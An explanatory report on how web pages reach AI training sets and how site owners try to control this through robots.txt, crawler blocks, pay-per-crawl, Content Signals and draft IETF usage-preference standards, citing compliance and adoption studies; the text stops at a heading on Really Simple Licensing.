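# Crawler blocking, pay-per-crawl and control over AI training data

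## How web pages reach training sets

A large language model, which powers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a very large collection of text called a training set. Developers measure its size in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words. Much of the text comes from the public web, where developers collect it with crawlers, programs that fetch pages automatically and in bulk. For most of the web's history, site owners let crawlers in without much thought because search engines used them too. Since 2023, many owners have changed their minds about crawlers that collect text for AI models. Some post requests for these crawlers to stay away, some refuse to serve them pages, and some ask for payment. These choices affect publishers' income, which texts future models learn from, and whether anyone outside the developer can find out what those texts were.

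### The path of one article

When a newspaper publishes an article online, the page sits on the newspaper's server and often also on those of a content delivery network, a company such as Cloudflare whose servers stand between websites and their visitors. A crawler finds the page's address through a link or the site's own list of pages, then requests the page. The request includes a user agent, a name that identifies the crawler, such as GPTBot for OpenAI's training crawler.

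Before requesting a page, a crawler whose operator follows convention fetches robots.txt, a public text file in which a site lists which crawlers may fetch which of its pages. OpenAI explains, in guidance for advertisers whose pages its crawlers cannot reach, that a disallow rule in robots.txt ends the attempt at once, and that a crawler the file does not block then meets whatever bot protection the site uses. The server then returns either the page or an error code. In October 2026, 38.9% of crawler requests ended in a 4xx error code, up from 33.1% in January, according to SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's public traffic data. These codes cover missing pages as well as refusals, so not every error was a block.

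If the server returns the hospital article, the developer's software strips out menus, adverts and code and stores the remaining text, usually with the address and the date. Filters discard spam, pages in unwanted languages and pages that a scoring program rates as poor. Deduplication software then finds identical and nearly identical texts and keeps one copy. If three aggregators have republished the article, the surviving copy may well be one of theirs. The developer then mixes the web text with books, computer code, licensed archives and other material, in proportions it seldom publishes, and trains the model on the result.

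Each passage used in training slightly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The finished model doesn't store the hospital article as a file, though models can sometimes reproduce passages that occurred often in training. In *Your site, your rules*, a Cloudflare post from July 2026, Lee and Becker describe training data as "permanently absorbed" into the model. That is about right, since the dependable way to remove one article's influence is to train again without it.

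The newspaper sees almost none of this process. Its server log records the request, the user agent and the response code, but everything after that happens on the developer's machines.

### Training, search and agent crawlers

The same article may draw AI-related visits for different reasons, and Lee and Becker sort these visits by behaviour. A training crawler collects content to train or fine-tune a model. A search crawler builds an index that a search engine or chatbot can use to answer later questions, ideally with a link. An agent acts for a particular person, usually in real time, as when someone asks a chatbot to open a newspaper's page and summarise it.

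OpenAI uses GPTBot to crawl for training, OAI-SearchBot to build the index behind ChatGPT's search features, and ChatGPT-User to fetch a page when a person asks for it, according to the trade news site PPC Land. A fourth crawler, OAI-AdsBot, checks the landing pages of adverts. A site can therefore disallow GPTBot and still appear in ChatGPT's search results. But OpenAI states that if a site allows both the training and the search crawler, it may use a single crawl for both purposes, so site owners cannot always tell from the crawler's name in their logs how OpenAI used a page. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Updates Its ChatGPT Crawler* reports that OpenAI has also reworded its documentation in a way that seems to exempt ChatGPT-User from robots.txt.

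Google, Apple and Microsoft each run a mixed-use crawler, which gathers pages for both search and training, so a site cannot block crawling for training without also blocking crawling for search.

### What the newspaper can do

The mildest step a site owner can take is a preference signal, a machine-readable statement of what others may do with the site's content, usually placed in robots.txt. The signal doesn't block crawlers, and Cloudflare (2025) notes that the technical standard behind robots.txt makes compliance voluntary. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025) reports that most leading AI crawlers respect the file. However, PPC Land's *Crawl-to-referral ratio* cites a measurement by TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots, in which 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that sites had disallowed.

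A network block refuses to serve the page to a crawler. It works without the crawler operator's cooperation, but the site or its content delivery network must be able to recognise the crawler. Any scraper can claim to be OpenAI's GPTBot, so a careful site checks that the request comes from one of the internet addresses OpenAI publishes. Bots disguised as ordinary browsers are harder to catch, and Cloudflare tries to identify them from traffic patterns. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of running such a bot alongside its declared crawler.

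A single setting can block some crawlers and only state a preference to others, which makes blocks and preferences easy to confuse. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) describes a setting that Cloudflare introduced on September 15, 2026. It blocks the training-only crawlers of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, but still gives the page to the search crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft, along with a published preference against training. Keeping the page out of those three companies' training then depends on whether each company honours the preference, and Microsoft is not aiming to support the new rule until early 2027.

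Site owners can charge crawlers for access instead of blocking them outright. Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl, which began as a private beta in July 2025, let owners choose whether to admit each crawler free, charge it or refuse it. Crawlers that had to pay received the web's long-unused "402 Payment Required" code. PPC Land reports that Cloudflare has since moved towards payment when an answer uses the content. Charging keeps out operators who will not pay, if the site can block them. It does little to stop a developer from getting the same article free elsewhere, and once a buyer has the text, only the terms of the sale limit its use.

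The newspaper's remaining option is to sue. A lawsuit can bring damages or push a developer into buying a licence, and a judge may order the defendant to destroy files. But a lawsuit comes after the copying, the newspaper needs evidence of the copying, and the order binds only the defendant. The law is also in dispute. Most AI companies hold that training on public web data is fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence.

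Preferences, blocks and prices don't affect copies that developers have already taken, and a court order to destroy files applies only to the defendant's copies. If the newspaper blocks every AI crawler tomorrow, it protects its future articles, but the hospital story stays in any collection that already holds it and can still be used to train the next model. *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up*, a newsletter article, argues that the barriers burden smaller and newer developers most, because larger ones have already built the same knowledge into their datasets.

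### Copies that bypass the site

The newspaper's defences also cover only its own server, and copies of its articles exist elsewhere. Common Crawl, a non-profit, keeps a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and a page it collected before the newspaper put up its block is still there. Aggregators republish articles, and forum users paste them into threads. Data vendors sell collections whose origins the buyer may not be able to check.

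Chatbot conversations are a less visible route into training sets. For example, a subscriber might paste a paywalled article into a chatbot and ask for a summary. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three main sources of information: what is publicly available on the internet, what the company obtains through partners, and what users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. Whether a particular conversation is used for training depends on the user's account and settings. Still, a newspaper's reporting could reach OpenAI's training data through any of the three sources even if the newspaper always blocked GPTBot.

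Because of these detours, control over training data involves more than access. Three terms describe what can go wrong.

Provenance is the record of where data came from, when someone collected it, and on what terms. If deduplication kept an aggregator's copy of the hospital article, the record lists the aggregator's address and omits the newspaper's objection to training.

Dataset bias is a systematic gap between the mix of texts in a training set and the mix it should represent. For example, if a newspaper covering a hospital closure blocks training crawlers but the hospital company's press office allows them, a model may learn about the closure mostly from press releases, even if no one intended this.

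Auditability means that people outside the developer can check what a model was trained on. If the developer publishes its training set, the newspaper can search it for a sentence from the article. Otherwise, the newspaper has only its server log, which is weak evidence because filters may have removed the text after GPTBot visited, or the text may have entered the training set without a GPTBot visit.

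### The old exchange

For about thirty years, site owners had a good reason to admit crawlers. Search engines copied their pages but sent them readers, who looked at adverts or took out subscriptions. Cloudflare measures this exchange by dividing the number of pages a company's bots crawl by the number of visits that come from the company's services. The table's 2025 figures come from Cloudflare, and its 2026 figures come from SEOmator, which took them from the same Cloudflare series.

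| Pages crawled per visit sent back | Jan 2025 | July 2025 | Jan 2026 | Oct 2026 (to the 30th) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 286,930 | 38,066 | 47,778 | 484 |
| OpenAI | 1,217 | 1,091 | 1,308 | 782 |
| Perplexity | 55 | 195 | 111 | 4,049 |
| Google | 3.8 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Anthropic's ratio fell sharply because Claude began to show links that people click, while Perplexity's rose because its crawling grew much faster than its referrals. All of these ratios are probably too high, because they count a visit only if the browser reports which site it came from, and chatbot apps often suppress that information. PPC Land therefore treats each ratio as an upper bound. The error can be large, as in OpenAI's October figure. That month, visits from ChatGPT to SEOmator's own website rose 48%, while the share reported as coming from ChatGPT fell from about half to almost none. News sites also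 do better than average. In the first week of August 2025, Anthropic's ratio was 2,500 for news and publications, against nearly 50,000 across all sites, according to Cloudflare's *A deeper look at AI crawlers* (2025).

Google's row hardly changes, and Google still accounted for 91% of the referrals that Cloudflare counted in October 2026, so few publishers risk blocking its crawler. But the exchange of content for traffic is weakening there too. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of cases when Google showed an AI summary and in 15% when it did not. Google called the method flawed. Cloudflare sells tools that publishers use against crawlers, so it has an interest in these numbers looking bad.

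### How much crawling is for training

Published answers range from under half to nearly nine tenths. The main ones all rest on Cloudflare's traffic data, and they differ largely because each is a share of a different total. The sources are Cloudflare's 2025 analysis; its July 2026 post *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear; a *Cloudflare Radar Special Report* on the first quarter of 2026; and two that republish the data, SEOmator and TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026).

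| Figure | Period | What it is a share of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% training | July 2025 | Requests from AI-only bots, leaving out Googlebot | Cloudflare |
| 89.3% "extractive" | Jan–March 2026 | AI crawler requests, with training and mixed-use crawling added together | *Cloudflare Radar Special Report* |
| 52% training | June 2026 | Requests from crawlers that Cloudflare sorts by purpose, mixed-use ones included | Weiss and colleagues |
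| 47.6% training | July–Sept 2026 | Verified AI crawler requests, mixed-use ones included | TechnologyChecker |
| 43.8% training | Oct 1–30, 2026 | AI-bot requests by declared purpose, mixed-use ones included | SEOmator |

TechnologyChecker finds that, with mixed-use crawlers counted throughout, training crawls rose from 40.8% of requests in the third quarter of 2025 to 47.6% a year later. Comparing only the first and last rows wrongly suggests that they nearly halved. Within 2026, training's share peaked in June and then slipped, while search crawling grew from 2.6% in January to 11.6% in October.

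The worst confusion is between crawler traffic and all traffic. In July 2026 PPC Land reported that bots made 57.4% of requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network, then gave training crawlers as 50.6% of "total traffic" and search bots as 10.7%. Those two shares add up to 61.3%, more than the figure for all bots, so they can only be shares of crawler requests. According to SEOmator, AI bots made 6.3% of all the requests that Cloudflare classified in October 2026, and mixed-use crawlers made another 4.0%. If training was 43.8% of that combined 10.3%, declared training crawls made up only roughly 4.5% of all requests.

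Even a figure with the right denominator needs a lookup date, because Cloudflare changes its labels. TechnologyChecker first recorded training at 40.2% for August 2026, but got 48.3% when it queried the same month again on October 1. The purpose labels also depend largely on what operators disclose about their own bots. All these percentages are based on requests, not articles. Cloudflare estimates that more than half the crawling by bots it considers legitimate fetches pages that have not changed since the last visit, so the hospital story may be counted many times.

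## Robots.txt rules for AI crawlers

The easiest way for a newspaper to object to AI training is to add a few lines to robots.txt. Martijn Koster, a webmaster, invented the file almost thirty years before GPTBot appeared, to solve a different problem.

### From a mailing list to a standard

In 1993 and 1994, crawlers often visited servers where they were unwelcome. Some sent requests too fast or fetched the same files repeatedly. Others followed endless trees of generated pages or triggered scripts with side effects, such as casting a vote. Crawlers overwhelmed Koster's own site, according to Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019). Koster posted a first proposal in 1993 and a revised one in July 1994. In *ANNOUNCE*, Koster (1994) wrote that most of the crawlers then running either already followed the method or had promised to.

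The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) contains the text that most crawler authors agreed on by mailing list. No standards body backed it, and Koster warned that it was "not enforced by anybody". At first robots.txt had only Disallow rules. Koster's *RFC, draft 1* (1996) added Allow, but the draft never became an official standard, and developers interpreted the rules somewhat differently for the next quarter century.

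In September 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, published *RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues. Three of the four authors, including Illyes, worked at Google. The standard specifies how crawlers should parse robots.txt and handle errors, but it does not oblige anyone to obey the file. Koster and colleagues write that the rules are "not a form of access authorization". They advise site owners who need to keep visitors out to use a security measure such as a password, because anyone can read robots.txt and look up the paths in it.

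### How a crawler reads the file

A robots.txt file consists of groups. Each group opens with one or more user-agent lines, which give a crawler's name or an asterisk for any crawler, and continues with Allow and Disallow lines, which give the beginning of a path. Suppose the newspaper wants readers to find its stories through ChatGPT's search, but wants to keep them away from OpenAI's training crawler and from CCBot, the crawler of the public archive Common Crawl. It also wants all crawlers to leave its subscriber pages alone. Its file could look like this:

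```
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
Disallow: /subscribers/

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /subscribers/
```

The second group applies to GPTBot and CCBot. Every path begins with a slash, so "Disallow: /" covers everything except robots.txt, which stays open to all crawlers.

OAI-SearchBot uses the first group. For a story in the news section, only the Allow line matches, so the crawler may fetch it. For a page under /subscribers/, both lines match, and the standard gives precedence to the longer path. "/subscribers/" has thirteen characters and "/" has one, so the crawler should not fetch the page. If an Allow and a Disallow rule are equivalent, the Allow rule applies.

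All other crawlers fall into the last group. The newspaper has to repeat the subscriber rule in the first group because a crawler that finds its own name ignores the asterisk group. Without the repeated line, OAI-SearchBot would be allowed to fetch pages that are off limits to unnamed crawlers. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, found simpler mistakes, such as a path without its opening slash, in about 1% of the sites they studied.

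If a site has no robots.txt file, the server answers with a code in the 400s, and the crawler may fetch anything. If the server returns an error code in the 500s, the crawler must assume that the whole site is off limits. If that error lasts for a long time (the standard suggests 30 days), the crawler may treat the file as missing or keep using an old copy. Crawlers should not normally use a stored copy for more than 24 hours, so a new rule can take a day to work.

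If a site's firewall answers a crawler's request for robots.txt with "403 Forbidden", the crawler may fetch everything on the site under the standard, because 403 is a code in the 400s. The firewall will probably block those pages too, but a researcher who checks only robots.txt will count the site as open.

### What the example leaves open

The newspaper's file has no rule for ClaudeBot, Anthropic's training crawler, so ClaudeBot is allowed to crawl every story outside the subscriber pages. So is any crawler launched later under a new name. To block a new one, the owner has to learn that it exists, find its exact name and edit the file, and by then the crawler may have finished its visit.

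Site owners could disallow all crawlers by default by writing "Disallow: /" in the asterisk group, then name the crawlers they want to allow. This covers future crawlers, but it also excludes web archives, academic researchers and small search engines that the owner hasn't named. Liu and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of popular sites did this in 2024.

A second gap is that the rules cover only fetching, not how the content is used afterwards. OpenAI tells site owners to disallow GPTBot if they do not want their content used for training, but the newspaper's file still lets OAI-SearchBot copy the hospital story. Companies say they do not train directly on what their search crawlers collect, but Liu and colleagues point out that site owners can neither enforce nor verify this.

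The file also covers only one host. If the newspaper keeps its blogs on a separate subdomain, it needs a second robots.txt file there.

### Names for AI crawlers

Site owners could not block OpenAI's crawler by name until the company announced GPTBot in August 2023. Other companies followed, and the larger ones have since split their crawlers by purpose. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) group the main crawlers as follows.

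| Operator | Collects training data | Builds a search index | Fetches a page for a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User |
| Perplexity | none listed | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User |
| Meta | Meta-ExternalAgent | none listed | Meta-ExternalFetcher |
| Common Crawl | CCBot | none listed | none listed |
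| ByteDance | Bytespider | none listed | none listed |

Google and Apple let site owners refuse AI training by disallowing Google-Extended or Applebot-Extended in robots.txt. These are opt-out labels rather than separate crawlers.

Crawler names do not always match what the crawlers do. When Liu and colleagues asked Meta's assistant to open a page in late 2024, it never used the name Meta-ExternalFetcher. Some requests came from Meta-ExternalAgent, which Meta also uses to collect training data, so a site could not block one use and allow the other.

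Website owners also get the names wrong. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) found in *Consent in Crisis* that 4.5% of the websites they examined disallowed "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web" but not ClaudeBot, the name Anthropic documents. Anthropic told them the other two names were not its own. Although these owners had decided to refuse Anthropic, ClaudeBot could still visit their sites without breaking any rule.

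### How restrictions spread in 2023 and 2024

*Consent in Crisis* is still the best-known measurement of how much training data these rules affect. Longpre and colleagues sampled domains from C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public training datasets built from Common Crawl's archive. They took the 2,000 domains that supplied the most tokens to each dataset, about 3,950 after removing overlaps, and added 10,000 drawn at random from the domains that appear in all three. For these roughly 14,000 domains, they collected monthly copies of robots.txt and the terms of service from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, covering January 2016 to April 2024.

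In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in the three datasets came from domains that fully restricted an AI crawler. By April 2024 the share was 5–7%. In C4 alone it was about 5%, but among C4's largest and best-maintained sources it was 28%. Most of the increase came after GPTBot and Google-Extended were introduced, and most of it came from sites that tightened existing rules.

These percentages estimate how much of C4's material a crawler that respected robots.txt could no longer collect in 2024. The text is still in C4, which dates from an April 2019 crawl. Longpre and colleagues counted a domain as restricted if it refused any one of seven organisations, including Google, OpenAI, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, so the effect on a particular developer was often much smaller. In April 2024, among C4's largest sources, OpenAI's crawlers faced full restrictions on 25.9% of tokens, Anthropic's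 and Common Crawl's on 13.3%, Google's AI crawler on 9.8% and Meta's on 4.1%. A developer who used Common Crawl's archive therefore faced restrictions on about half as much of this text as OpenAI did.

The study's other well-known figure, that 45% of C4 is off limits, comes from a separate count of terms of service. It does not include the 5%, and the two figures cannot be added together. Terms of service are legal text written for people, and Longpre and colleagues note that most crawlers do not heed them. The estimate also has a wide margin of error. A related table in the study puts the share of C4 under restrictive terms at 43.2%, plus or minus 15 percentage points.

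The restrictions were uneven. Among the largest sources, the share of news tokens under full restriction rose from 3% to nearly 45% in a year. Of the 2,000 largest domains, 26.5% had a restrictive robots.txt, compared with 3.4% of the random sample, which consists mostly of blogs, shops and the websites of organisations and individuals. A crawler that obeys robots.txt would therefore lose news and forums but keep company websites, the same kind of dataset bias as in the hospital story.

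Liu and colleagues later estimated that the software Longpre's team used to read robots.txt had misread about 10% of files. The software overlooked many Disallow lines, which would have made restrictions look rarer than they were. Longpre's team has since corrected the error.

### Adoption since 2024

Longpre and colleagues expected restrictions to keep rising, with a further 2–4% of all tokens falling under them by April 2025. Liu and colleagues found a less steady trend among 40,455 sites that stayed in the 100,000 most popular from October 2022 to October 2024. Blocking jumped after October 2023, then levelled off, and it fell slightly among the very largest sites at the end of the period. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 sites removed their rules against GPTBot. Many belonged to publishers that had sold OpenAI a licence, such as Condé Nast and Dotdash Meredith.

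Liu and colleagues counted 79 sites with a rule that explicitly allowed GPTBot. Licensing deals explain some of these, but the group also included shopping sites and popular right-wing misinformation sites, whose owners may want language models to learn from their content.

Later counts use different samples and measure different things.

| Date | Sites examined | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
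| Late 2024 | 2,551 most popular sites | 12–14% fully refuse at least one AI crawler | Liu and colleagues |
| Late 2024 | 37,904 other popular sites | 8–10% fully refuse at least one AI crawler | Liu and colleagues |
| 2025 | Robots.txt files on Cloudflare's top 10,000 domains | 7.8% disallow GPTBot | Cloudflare |
| 2026 | 11,100 popular landing pages | 12.7% disallow an AI crawler by name | Zyte |
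| October 5, 2026 | 4,261 robots.txt files | 12.8% disallow GPTBot | SEOmator |
| October 7, 2026 | 569 startup websites | 3.2% block at least one training crawler | Mehri and colleagues |

The Cloudflare figure and the one in SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026) both come from Cloudflare's scans of popular sites, so the rise from 7.8% to 12.8% is the closest to a like-for-like trend. It suggests that blocking started growing again. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) reports a similar level, with 8.4% of all the sites it examined disallowing GPTBot, or about 11% of those with a robots.txt file.

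Zyte, which sells web-scraping services, gives more prominence to its estimate that nearly 40% of sites effectively block AI crawlers. The estimate comes from a sample of 11,100 landing pages, described in Andrews's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*. More than two thirds of that share are sites that, by Zyte's count, block all bots through the asterisk group. This is hard to reconcile with the figure of under 2% that Liu and colleagues found for 2024, or with the startup study, which found no such block among 569 sites. A broader definition of a wildcard block is a likelier explanation than a jump from 2% to 27% in two years, so the 12.7% figure is safer to use.

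Mehri and colleagues examined a part of the web that earlier studies had neglected. On October 7, 2026, they read the robots.txt files of a random sample of 600 business software and financial technology companies backed by Y Combinator, a startup investor. Of the 569 sites that returned a usable response, 467 (82.1%) had no rule naming any AI crawler. Eighteen blocked at least one training crawler, and 15 of those blocked no AI search crawlers. The other three were the only sites that blocked a search crawler. The researchers have an interest in the subject because they run a company that sells measurements of brands' visibility in AI answers, but they published their data.

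The low rate makes sense because startups want people to find their websites, which are mostly marketing and documentation. It is also close to the 3.4% that Longpre and colleagues found in a random sample in 2024, although the two studies define a restriction differently. Large publishers account for most of the refusals.

A robots.txt file can name a crawler without blocking it. In the startup study, 98 files had a group for GPTBot, but at most 11 of them blocked it from the pages tested. On popular sites, GPTBot is both the AI crawler that owners most often disallow and the one they most often explicitly allow, according to Cloudflare data cited in *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a licensing protocol.

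These counts exclude sites that block crawlers at the network level but not in robots.txt. When Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular sites in October 2024 under two user-agent names associated with Anthropic, 1,433 blocked the visitor. Only 35 of those had robots.txt rules against the same names.

### Who can edit the file

Koster recognized in 1994 that only a server's administrator could maintain robots.txt, not the people who wrote the pages. This limit matters more now that many people publish through hosting services. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading an explanation, 75% of those who hadn't heard of it said they were likely to use it.

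The researchers also examined 1,182 artists' websites and the eight hosting plans most common among them. For most of these artists, the hosting company's default determined whether robots.txt disallowed AI crawlers. Only the paid version of Wix let customers edit the file, and none of the artists on it had done so. Squarespace offered a switch that disallows ten AI crawlers, and 17% of its artists had turned it on. On the other six plans, artists could not change how the file treated AI crawlers. Carbonmade disallowed GPTBot and CCBot for every customer. The robots.txt files on the other five plans did not disallow any AI crawlers, though Weebly's servers blocked ClaudeBot and Bytespider, and ArtStation gave all automated visitors a captcha-like challenge.

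### Which crawlers obey

To test compliance, Liu and colleagues set up two small websites. One site's robots.txt disallowed all crawlers with an asterisk, and the other's listed each AI crawler by name. From September 2024 to March 2025, nine AI crawlers visited unprompted. Seven followed the rules: GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot, Amazonbot, Applebot and Meta-ExternalAgent. ByteDance's Bytespider read the file and fetched the pages anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file, and the researchers could not explain why.

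This is fairly good news for owners worried about training, since the declared training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl all stayed away. But 12 of the 21 crawlers on the researchers' list never visited, so the test provides no evidence about them. The researchers also identified visitors mainly by their declared names and their addresses, so they could not have recognised an AI company's crawler that hid both.

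Crawlers that fetch a page for a user complied with robots.txt much less often. In November 2024 the researchers asked chatbots to open the two test sites. The built-in assistants of ChatGPT and Meta followed the file and declined. The researchers also found 23 crawlers, run by outside companies, that fetch pages for other apps inside ChatGPT. One followed the file properly, and 20 never fetched it.

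Mehri and colleagues summarise a different controlled experiment, in which Kim and colleagues varied the robots.txt files on their own servers and recorded how bots that declared their identity responded. Compliance depended on the type of bot and fell as the rules became stricter, so crawlers are more likely to obey a minor restriction than a request to stay out altogether.

The ChatGPT result predates OpenAI's December 2025 rewording of its documentation on ChatGPT-User. OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply because a person starts the request. PPC Land (2026) reports that Perplexity takes the same position on Perplexity-User, as does Google on its own user-triggered fetchers. Anthropic says all three of its bots respect robots.txt.

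The most common figures on compliance come from TollBit, which sells publishers a paywall for AI bots and so profits when robots.txt looks ineffective. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) counted 26 million AI requests that violated robots.txt in March 2025. Its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13.26% of all AI bot requests did so in the second quarter, about four times an earlier level. Digiday reports that the share reached 30% by the fourth quarter, with ChatGPT violating robots.txt the most.

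Part of this rise may come from site owners disallowing more bots, which turns previously permitted requests into violations even if the bots behave exactly as before. TollBit also counts every request to a disallowed address as a violation, whatever the operator's stated policy, including fetches that OpenAI considers exempt.

The 15% figure for Europe in the first half of 2026, from TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2026), is a share of the bots that open pages for users, not a share of requests. It therefore cannot show that compliance improved from 30%, and it does not apply to training crawlers. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and YouBot stood out, each breaking the rules of almost half the European sites that had disallowed it by name. PPC Land points out that a newer bot may appear compliant only because few sites have a rule against it. Only 9% of European sites disallow Claude-User, compared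 with 26% in North America. Even so, crawlers ignored the rules of the median European site nearly three times as often as those of the median North American site, according to Digiday.

### The Perplexity dispute

Cloudflare made the best-known accusation in August 2025, when it published evidence that Perplexity was using undeclared bots to fetch pages from sites that had disallowed its declared bot. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells blocking tools, but it also has an unusually good view of the traffic. Perplexity rejected the accusation, arguing that its assistant is not crawling when it opens a page to answer a user's question.

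Koster's 1994 text gives that argument some support, because it defines robots as programs that traverse many pages by following links, and an assistant that opens one page for one person does not do that. RFC 9309, by Koster and colleagues, defines crawlers more broadly as "automated clients", but it has no rule for requests that a person sets off. The newspaper loses the same reader whether a program fetches one page or a thousand. The argument also does not address the other half of the charge, that Perplexity did not make these requests under its own name. If Perplexity believed that robots.txt did not apply to them, it could have identified itself and let site owners decide whether to serve them.

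## New ways to state what content may be used for

A newspaper may want search engines to index its stories but not want AI companies to train on them. Ordinary robots.txt rules can't express this directly, because they cover only which pages a crawler may fetch.

Three projects have tried to add a way to state what content may be used for: Cloudflare's Content Signals, a pair of draft standards at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and a licence format called Really Simple Licensing. All three are preference signals that can work through an extra line in robots.txt.

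### Content Signals

Cloudflare (2025) introduced Content Signals in September 2025 as a line with up to three entries, which a site sets to yes or no:

- `search` covers building a search index and showing links and short excerpts, but not AI-written summaries.
- `ai-input` covers feeding a page to a model so that the model can use it in an answer.
- `ai-train` covers training or fine-tuning a model.

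The newspaper could write its wish like this:

```
User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Allow: /
```

The newspaper has left out `ai-input`, which covers use in AI answers. Under Cloudflare's policy, omitting a signal neither grants nor restricts permission. An owner can therefore object to training before deciding about AI answers, but a chatbot operator gets no instruction on the use most likely to draw readers away from the newspaper.

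The definitions are in comment lines, which crawlers skip. Cloudflare wrote them for people to read, as conditions that visitors accept by accessing the site.

In July 2026 Cloudflare began testing a fourth entry, `use`, to specify what a bot may keep and share afterwards. Lee and Becker describe three levels. With `immediate`, a bot may interact with the page but store nothing. With `reference`, it may index the page, quote excerpts and link back. With `full`, it may summarise and reproduce the content.

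`use=reference` overlaps with `ai-input`, since a site that writes it has in effect declined AI summaries. In 2025 Cloudflare left `ai-input` out of the robots.txt files it manages for customers because, it wrote, "we don't want to guess" their preference. In July 2026 it added `use=reference` to all those files, which comes close to guessing their preference on AI summaries.

Cloudflare also penalizes bots that it catches abusing the signals. They lose their "Verified" status, and sites on its network then stop admitting them. This could work against an operator that republishes whole articles, because anyone can see the copies. Cloudflare would find it much harder to catch a breach of `ai-train=no`, because training happens on the developer's own machines.

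### The IETF drafts

An IETF working group called AI Preferences is writing two linked documents, one that defines categories of use and one that explains how a site attaches its preferences to pages. In the September 2026 version of the vocabulary, Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define three categories, which a site can set to y or n:

- `train-ai` means using content to change the learned parameters of a generative model. Training a model that only classifies or ranks things doesn't count.
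- `ai-use` means giving content to a generative model as input, unless the user supplied it directly.
- `search` means selecting pages and sending people to them, with a link to the original and with excerpts only to help people judge relevance. Summaries don't count.

The exception in `ai-use` covers a subscriber who pastes a paywalled article into a chatbot. The group has not decided whether the exception also covers someone who pastes only the article's address. Cloudflare and Perplexity disagreed over much the same question.

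The `search` category overrides the other two. If the newspaper writes `search=y`, a search company may train models on its stories even if the newspaper also writes `train-ai=n`, as long as the models and their output are used only for that kind of search. If the newspaper leaves out a category, its preference for that category is "unknown", and Keller and Thomson take no position on what a developer should then do.

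Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, provide two ways to attach a preference. A server can send a Content-Usage header with each page, or the site can add Content-Usage lines to robots.txt. Suppose the newspaper is happy for models to learn from its About pages but not from its stories:

```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: search=y, train-ai=n
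Content-Usage: /about/ search=y, train-ai=y
```

As with Allow and Disallow, the rule with the longest matching path applies. The newspaper has to repeat `search=y` in the last line because otherwise its search preference for the About pages would be unknown. When two usage preferences for the same path conflict, the more restrictive one applies, whereas Allow takes precedence over Disallow in a tie.

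A crawler follows the robots.txt that was current when it fetched the page, so a preference added today doesn't cover last month's copy of the hospital story until the crawler fetches the story again. Illyes and Thomson leave open how to embed a preference in the content itself, partly because plain text has no standard place for one. A copy on an aggregator's site therefore carries the aggregator's preference, if any.

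### What the working group disagreed about

According to the IETF group's website, members could not reach consensus at an earlier last call, and the chairs moved to a minimal version without the contentious terms. At a March 2026 meeting he ran, Mark Nottingham said the group made progress at its interim meetings but little between them, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026).

In March 2026, members of the IETF's AIPREF working group disagreed about how broadly to define training and how the definition should treat "fine-tuning" (*AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting*, 2026). In April, two participants, Bradley Silver and Erin Simon, asked for finer-grained signals, particularly on how private agreements override general preferences (*AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes*, 2026).

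The headings in the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-aipref-01* (2026) show that the same meeting also discussed whether categories should follow the purpose of a use or the technology behind it. The choice matters because search engines now write some of their results with generative models. The September draft defines `search` by purpose and `train-ai` by type of model. A separate proposal by an individual participant, the IETF's *AIPREF Vocabulary Exclusions* (2026), would add exceptions, such as one for heritage organisations that provide access to historical web collections.

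Neither document is a standard yet. The group first planned to send them to the IETF's steering group, which approves standards, in August 2025. Its history page, the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, shows that it then moved the date to August 2026, which it also missed. The attachment draft had lapsed by July, and Illyes and Thomson revived it as version 05 on August 19. Version 07 of the vocabulary, published that month by Keller and Thomson, had only `train-ai` and `search`. Version 08 added `ai-use` in September and was still the latest in late November. Version 08 opens with a warning that its contents do not reflect the group's consensus.

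The drafts expire in February and March 2027 unless the group renews them. *AIPREF Content-Usage*, documentation from the website-auditing software company Lumar, found on October 5, 2026 that nobody had deployed them beyond the draft authors' own demos.

### Really Simple Licensing

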